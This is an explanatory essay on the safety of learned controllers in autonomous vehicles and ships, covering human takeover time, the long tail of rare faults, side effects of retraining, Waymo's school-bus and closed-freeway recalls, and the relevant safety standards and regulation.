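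At 30 metres per second, a car travels 90 metres in three seconds. Liang and colleagues' monitor warned of the failures it caught about 1.5 seconds ahead on average, so an attentive driver would often be too late. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. A car can safely hand over to a person only if its fallback can keep it out of danger for as long as the slowest drivers need to take over, perhaps ten seconds or more.

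People usually have more time to take over a ship than a road vehicle, but an officer who comes from another part of the ship at night has to let their eyes adjust to the dark, find the other vessels and work out why the alarm went off. The officer also needs to know the rudder angle, because if the learned controller has been holding a large angle against the wind, centring the rudder may make the ship swing suddenly.

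The false alarm rate also affects how people respond. At 3.6 false alarms an hour, an officer who works 2,000 hours a year would deal with about 36,000 of them in the five years before the first real danger. Few people would still treat the next alarm as urgent. If engineers removed all the false alarms, the same officer would wait five years for the first alarm and have no practice in responding to it. Regular simulator drills could help, especially if they include cases in which the fallback has already used up most of the available time.

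Human operators are more useful when they don't have to hurry. After Nesti and colleagues' rover made a safety stop, an operator had to acknowledge it before the learned controller could drive again. Because the rover was stationary, the operator had time to look for the cause. Remote staff for a fleet of cars also have time, as long as the cars have stopped somewhere harmless and only a few need help at once.

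## Does correcting the failures that are found remove the others?

When a learned controller fails in service, its developer normally looks for the cause, corrects the software and sends the new version to every vehicle. How much this helps depends on how many other faults remain and how often each one causes a failure.

### Two systems with the same failure rate

Suppose two systems each fail once in 1,000 hours on average. In the first, a single fault causes every failure. The second has 1,000 faults, and each causes a failure once in a million hours. Both run for 10,000 hours, and the developers then correct every fault that has caused a failure:

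| | One fault | 1,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures in 10,000 hours | 10 | 10 |
| Typical number of different causes | 1 | 10 |
| Failure rate after the corrections | Zero | One in 1,010 hours |

The first system is cured. The second still has 99% of its risk, although its developers worked ten times as hard.

If they kept going and corrected each fault as soon as it caused a failure, they would need about 693,000 hours of operation to halve the failure rate, which is 79 years for one ship that never stops. A bigger fleet finds its faults sooner, mostly because the failures happen sooner. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would halve the rate in ten weeks, but they would have about 500 failures in that time.

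### Koopman's long tail

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks open roads are like the second system. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues that a huge number of rare events are each too unlikely to appear in the training data, but their combined risk is too large to ignore. He compares this to learning lottery payouts from a million Powerball tickets. The sample would almost certainly lack the grand prize, whose odds are about 1 in 292 million.

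Many of these cases involve only familiar things, such as pedestrians, poles and stop signs, which any decent training set includes. If a person rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. But if the person is a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. The only difference may be whether the pole is fixed in the ground, which a camera might not see.

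Koopman doubts that anyone will collect enough training data in the foreseeable future to cover the tail. He thinks that covering enough of it to make the remaining risk acceptable is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

But his essay gives no count of faults or failures, and part of its argument is circular. He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, then says that any mistake a car makes without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition, so no mistake could count against his view. There is also some evidence that corrections help. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, which would be unlikely if every remaining fault were as rare as those in the second system. Changes in where the cars drive could also explain some of the fall.

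Small, closed tasks can be much more like the first system. Three rounds of searching and rule-writing removed most of the avoidable losses in Hè and colleagues' computer-network controller. But the researchers had limited the conditions they searched, and nobody can set such limits on the conditions that arise in a city.

### What data would tell them apart?

The most useful evidence is how often failures repeat. Suppose a developer leaves the software unchanged for a while and sorts the failures by cause. The number of causes seen exactly once, divided by the hours of running, estimates the combined rate of failures from causes that haven't appeared yet. Statisticians call this Good-Turing estimation.

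In the first system, one cause appears about ten times and none appears exactly once, so the estimated failure rate after correction is zero. In the second, ten causes appear once each, so the estimate is ten failures in 10,000 hours, the same as the original rate. If one cause had produced six of the ten failures and four others had produced one each, the estimate would be four in 10,000 hours, so correcting all five causes would cut the rate by about 60%. The estimate is rough with so few failures, since a count of four is compatible with a true average anywhere from one to ten.

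To find out whether correcting one failure removes others, a company could replay each later failure in simulation with the earlier faults put back, or check whether the correction for one failure would have prevented the others. Neither test requires leaving a known dangerous fault in a vehicle or ship, which no responsible company would do just to collect better data. Outsiders can't run either test because they would need to know the cause of every failure, including harmless ones, and the miles driven on each software version.

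Failures are also hard to sort by cause, because different faults can produce the same behavior. Two cars might illegally pass a school bus, one because of a bad rule and the other because a remote worker misread a picture. A newspaper would report both as the same failure, although an engineer would count two faults.

### What retraining changes

A programmer who corrects one line of ordinary code can often see which other parts of the program use it. But retraining a network adjusts many weights at once, and most of them also affect its behaviour in situations unrelated to the failure.

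The faulty autopilot from the third section shows how this happens. Write its formula with two adjustable weights, p and q:

rudder = p × (e + r) - q × max(0, e + r - 1.5)

At first p is 1 and q is 8. A developer discovers the failure at e = r = 0.95 and trains the network on that one case until it gives the right answer. Training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Here p has nearly five times as much effect as q, so training mostly changes p, the weight that was already right. It ends with p at about 2.61 and q at about 7.66:

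| e | r | Right command | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.9 | -1.3 | 1.9 |

The reported failure is gone, but the autopilot now steers more than two and a half times too hard in ordinary conditions.

Developers avoid this by mixing the new cases with the old training data. In this example, the mixing works perfectly because the old data hold p at 1 and the new case pushes q to zero. In a large network, the old data preserve only the behaviour they record, so retraining can still spoil the response to an unrecorded combination of inputs that the network used to handle correctly.

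The developer also has to decide how much weight to give the new cases. One copy of a case among a million examples would hardly affect the network. But if the developer repeats the case 10,000 times, the network trains as though the danger were common, and it may start braking for things that only resemble the danger.

Koopman adds that retraining may not remove the fault. He speculates that this is a particular problem with networks trained end to end, where it can take a lot of work to find which data would change a bad behavior.

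### Crashes that fade from training

A controller that learns by trial and error also has fewer crashes to learn from as it improves, because its training data come from its own runs. Suppose it trains on batches of 1,000 runs. When it crashes in one run out of ten, each batch contains about 100 crashes. Once it crashes in only one run out of 10,000, about 90% of batches contain none. Updates from these batches still change the weights, and the controller may gradually lose what it had learned about the dangerous states, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

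Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, suspected this was happening to their simulated car. The car had to reach a target without hitting the boundaries or another, randomly moving car, and it scored +1 for arriving and -1 for a collision. Its steering and throttle responded differently in each run, and its position readings were noisy. The best of four training methods produced a controller they considered nearly optimal, but it still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of training steps.

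To keep crashes in the training data, the program saved the starting state of every run that ended with a negative score and began some later runs from those states. This noticeably changed the network's estimates of how good or bad each situation was, and the car drove more cautiously, but its average score didn't improve.

Forgetting is only their conjecture, and noise in the position readings could also explain the crashes. The typical error was a tenth of the arena's width, so even a controller that forgot nothing would probably have hit something occasionally. Restarting from a saved state also doesn't recreate the crash, since the other car may move differently the second time.

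The average score is also a weak test of the remedy. If replay had cut crashes from two runs in 100 to one, the average would have risen by only about 0.02, and a few more runs in which the cautious car never reached the target could have cancelled that gain. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether replay prevented any crashes. Phan and colleagues' rover did much better after retraining on its own mistakes, but it faced only stationary obstacles.

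### Stopped school buses

Waymo's recalls are the best public record of what happens after a company corrects a driving fault. American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and to wait until the signals end. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses, then drove on before the signals ended.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December, explains the fault. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature had caused no known trouble of this kind until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off. The update to one part of the system had therefore made an existing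 feature dangerous as a side effect.

Waymo traced the first known event to 22 September and knew of 12 related police citations, but no collisions had occurred. It corrected the software between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems.

The violations continued. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

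The car had detected that it might need to wait, and the November correction may have worked as intended. The wrong answer came from the person who was there to catch the software's mistakes. Koopman lists this among the weaknesses of remote assistance, because a car that needs a person's answer usually cannot tell when that answer is wrong.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the remedy was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential and notes that a query is not a finding that the remedy failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits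 Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

A majority of incidents after the correction is weak evidence that the correction failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period since the correction is close to a year and the fleet has grown. If there had been 15 incidents in the two months before and 25 in the ten months after, most would have come after the correction even though the monthly rate had fallen by two thirds. Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because schools were closed for part of the time since March and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the car. The number of stopped school buses the cars met before and after the correction would resolve much of this uncertainty, but it isn't public.

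### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, as EVwire notes. About five months later, its cars started driving into roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents:

| Date in 2026 | Place | Cars | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Passed ramp closure signs |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | Passed ramp closure signs |
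| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes |

All 13 cases happened on three dates, so they are closer to three independent observations than to 13 for estimating how many kinds of closure the cars misread.

After the April incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of planned closures, but the May incidents still followed. In its NHTSA filing, Waymo said that in May the cars may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other dangers on the freeway, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. The filing doesn't specify which cars made which error or whether a trained network was responsible.

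Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May and reported a recall of 3,871 vehicles on 12 June. The new software recognised roadworks better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in a closed lane. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to the amended filing. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return in Phoenix to 29 July, possibly because it counts from the first public rides.

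The correction didn't stop the failures for long. Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which describes Waymo's next recall filing. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then banned the cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the order took effect on 11 November but became public only on the 17th. The DMV cited three cars that had entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another that had tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280.

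Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and suspended freeway driving in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a second recall for closed lanes, this time without a finished remedy. It explained that the cars may enter a closed lane in unusual circumstances (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A spokesperson told Engadget that such recalls were standard steps in validating the technology as it expands to more complex driving (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

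Neither of the two imaginary systems fits this record well. One correction clearly didn't fix the problem, but the later failures were related to the earlier ones. People use "closed lane" to describe a very wide range of scenes, including a sign on a ramp, a row of cones and a police car weaving across the road. A correction can work in scenes that resemble the recorded incidents and still miss many others. The June remedy may still have reduced the failure rate, but nobody outside Waymo can tell without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after it.

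The ban keeps the cars out of the conditions in which some faults matter, so it also removes the risk from freeway faults that nobody has found. If 300 of the second system's 1,000 faults can cause failures only on freeways, the ban removes 30% of the risk at once, while correcting ten faults removes 1%. But the company can't offer freeway service during the ban, and the cars stop collecting the freeway experience that might reveal the remaining faults.

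### An officer hidden by traffic

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, for a failure much closer to a rare combination of inputs. According to AutoSpies' account of the filing, a Waymo car stopped on 8 May 2026 when an officer directing traffic by hand signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

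Officers, crossing traffic and blocked views are all familiar, and the Waymo car responded correctly to the officer while he or she was visible, but it apparently stopped following the instruction once the officer was out of view. Uber's software in Tempe had failed in a comparable way eight years earlier, when it discarded Herzberg's previous positions. Both systems failed because they dropped information that was still valid. Uber's correction did not fix Waymo's cars, and a developer who had studied the Tempe report only as a lesson about pedestrians with bicycles could easily have missed the connection.

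Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, almost six months after the crash.

### What the rules ask about unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles from 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the sensors or software can't cope with the situation. It divides situations into four groups. The towed pickup that two Waymo cars hit in Phoenix was in a different group before and after the crash:

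| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | An ordinary parked pickup | Combinations nobody has tested that the car would handle |
| Unsafe | The towed pickup, after the crash and before the correction | The towed pickup, before the crash |

Under the standard, developers have to reduce the risk from known unsafe situations and search for unknown ones, for example through varied road driving and simulation. Since they will never find them all, they also have to set a target for the remaining risk and give evidence that they have met it, which again raises the problem of the enormous test distances described in the sixth section. A crash reveals one unknown unsafe situation, and a correction then makes it safe, but neither shows how many others remain unknown.

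UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. The developer also has to keep checking the claims while the vehicle is in service. If one claim is that cars stay stopped for school buses, a single car that drives on is evidence against it, even if the street is empty. The developer then has to correct the software and find out why the argument was wrong. This is a better response to a long tail than waiting for crashes, because near misses are far more common. But the standard doesn't set a required failure rate, and American federal law doesn't require companies to follow it.

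For ships, the International Maritime Organization has been writing a code for autonomous vessels. It planned a voluntary version for May 2026, then a period of gathering experience, and a mandatory version in force from 2032. Under the drafts, the operator defines the conditions in which the ship may run autonomously and a safe state for the ship to enter when it is outside those conditions. This helps with hazards the operator can recognise, such as a storm, but helps less with a combination of readings that are each within their limits.

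Autonomous ships will also build up experience slowly. Fifty ships sailing 6,000 hours a year each would log 300,000 hours a year. Four thousand robotaxis driving ten hours a day log nearly that much in a week.

The United Nations forum that writes vehicle regulations scheduled a June 2026 vote on draft rules for automated driving systems. The rules would require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, a safety case and test results, to monitor their vehicles in service, and to report safety problems to the authorities. Countries that use type approval would check this before the vehicles go on sale.

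In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles without advance government approval, and NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect. A recall covers one defect and one remedy, so it suits the first imaginary system much better than the second. NHTSA can ask whether a remedy worked, as it is now doing with the school buses, but a company can complete every recall it files without showing how much risk remains from faults it hasn't found.

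California has gone further with rules the DMV adopted in April 2026, which let it restrict where a fleet operates. Its freeway order lasts until Waymo demonstrates that its corrective actions work, but the DMV hasn't published how many incident-free freeway miles that would take. If it asked for 95% confidence that incursions happen less than once in a million freeway miles, Waymo would need three million miles without one, by the rule of three. Waymo can't drive those miles without a human driver on the California freeways where the incidents occurred.
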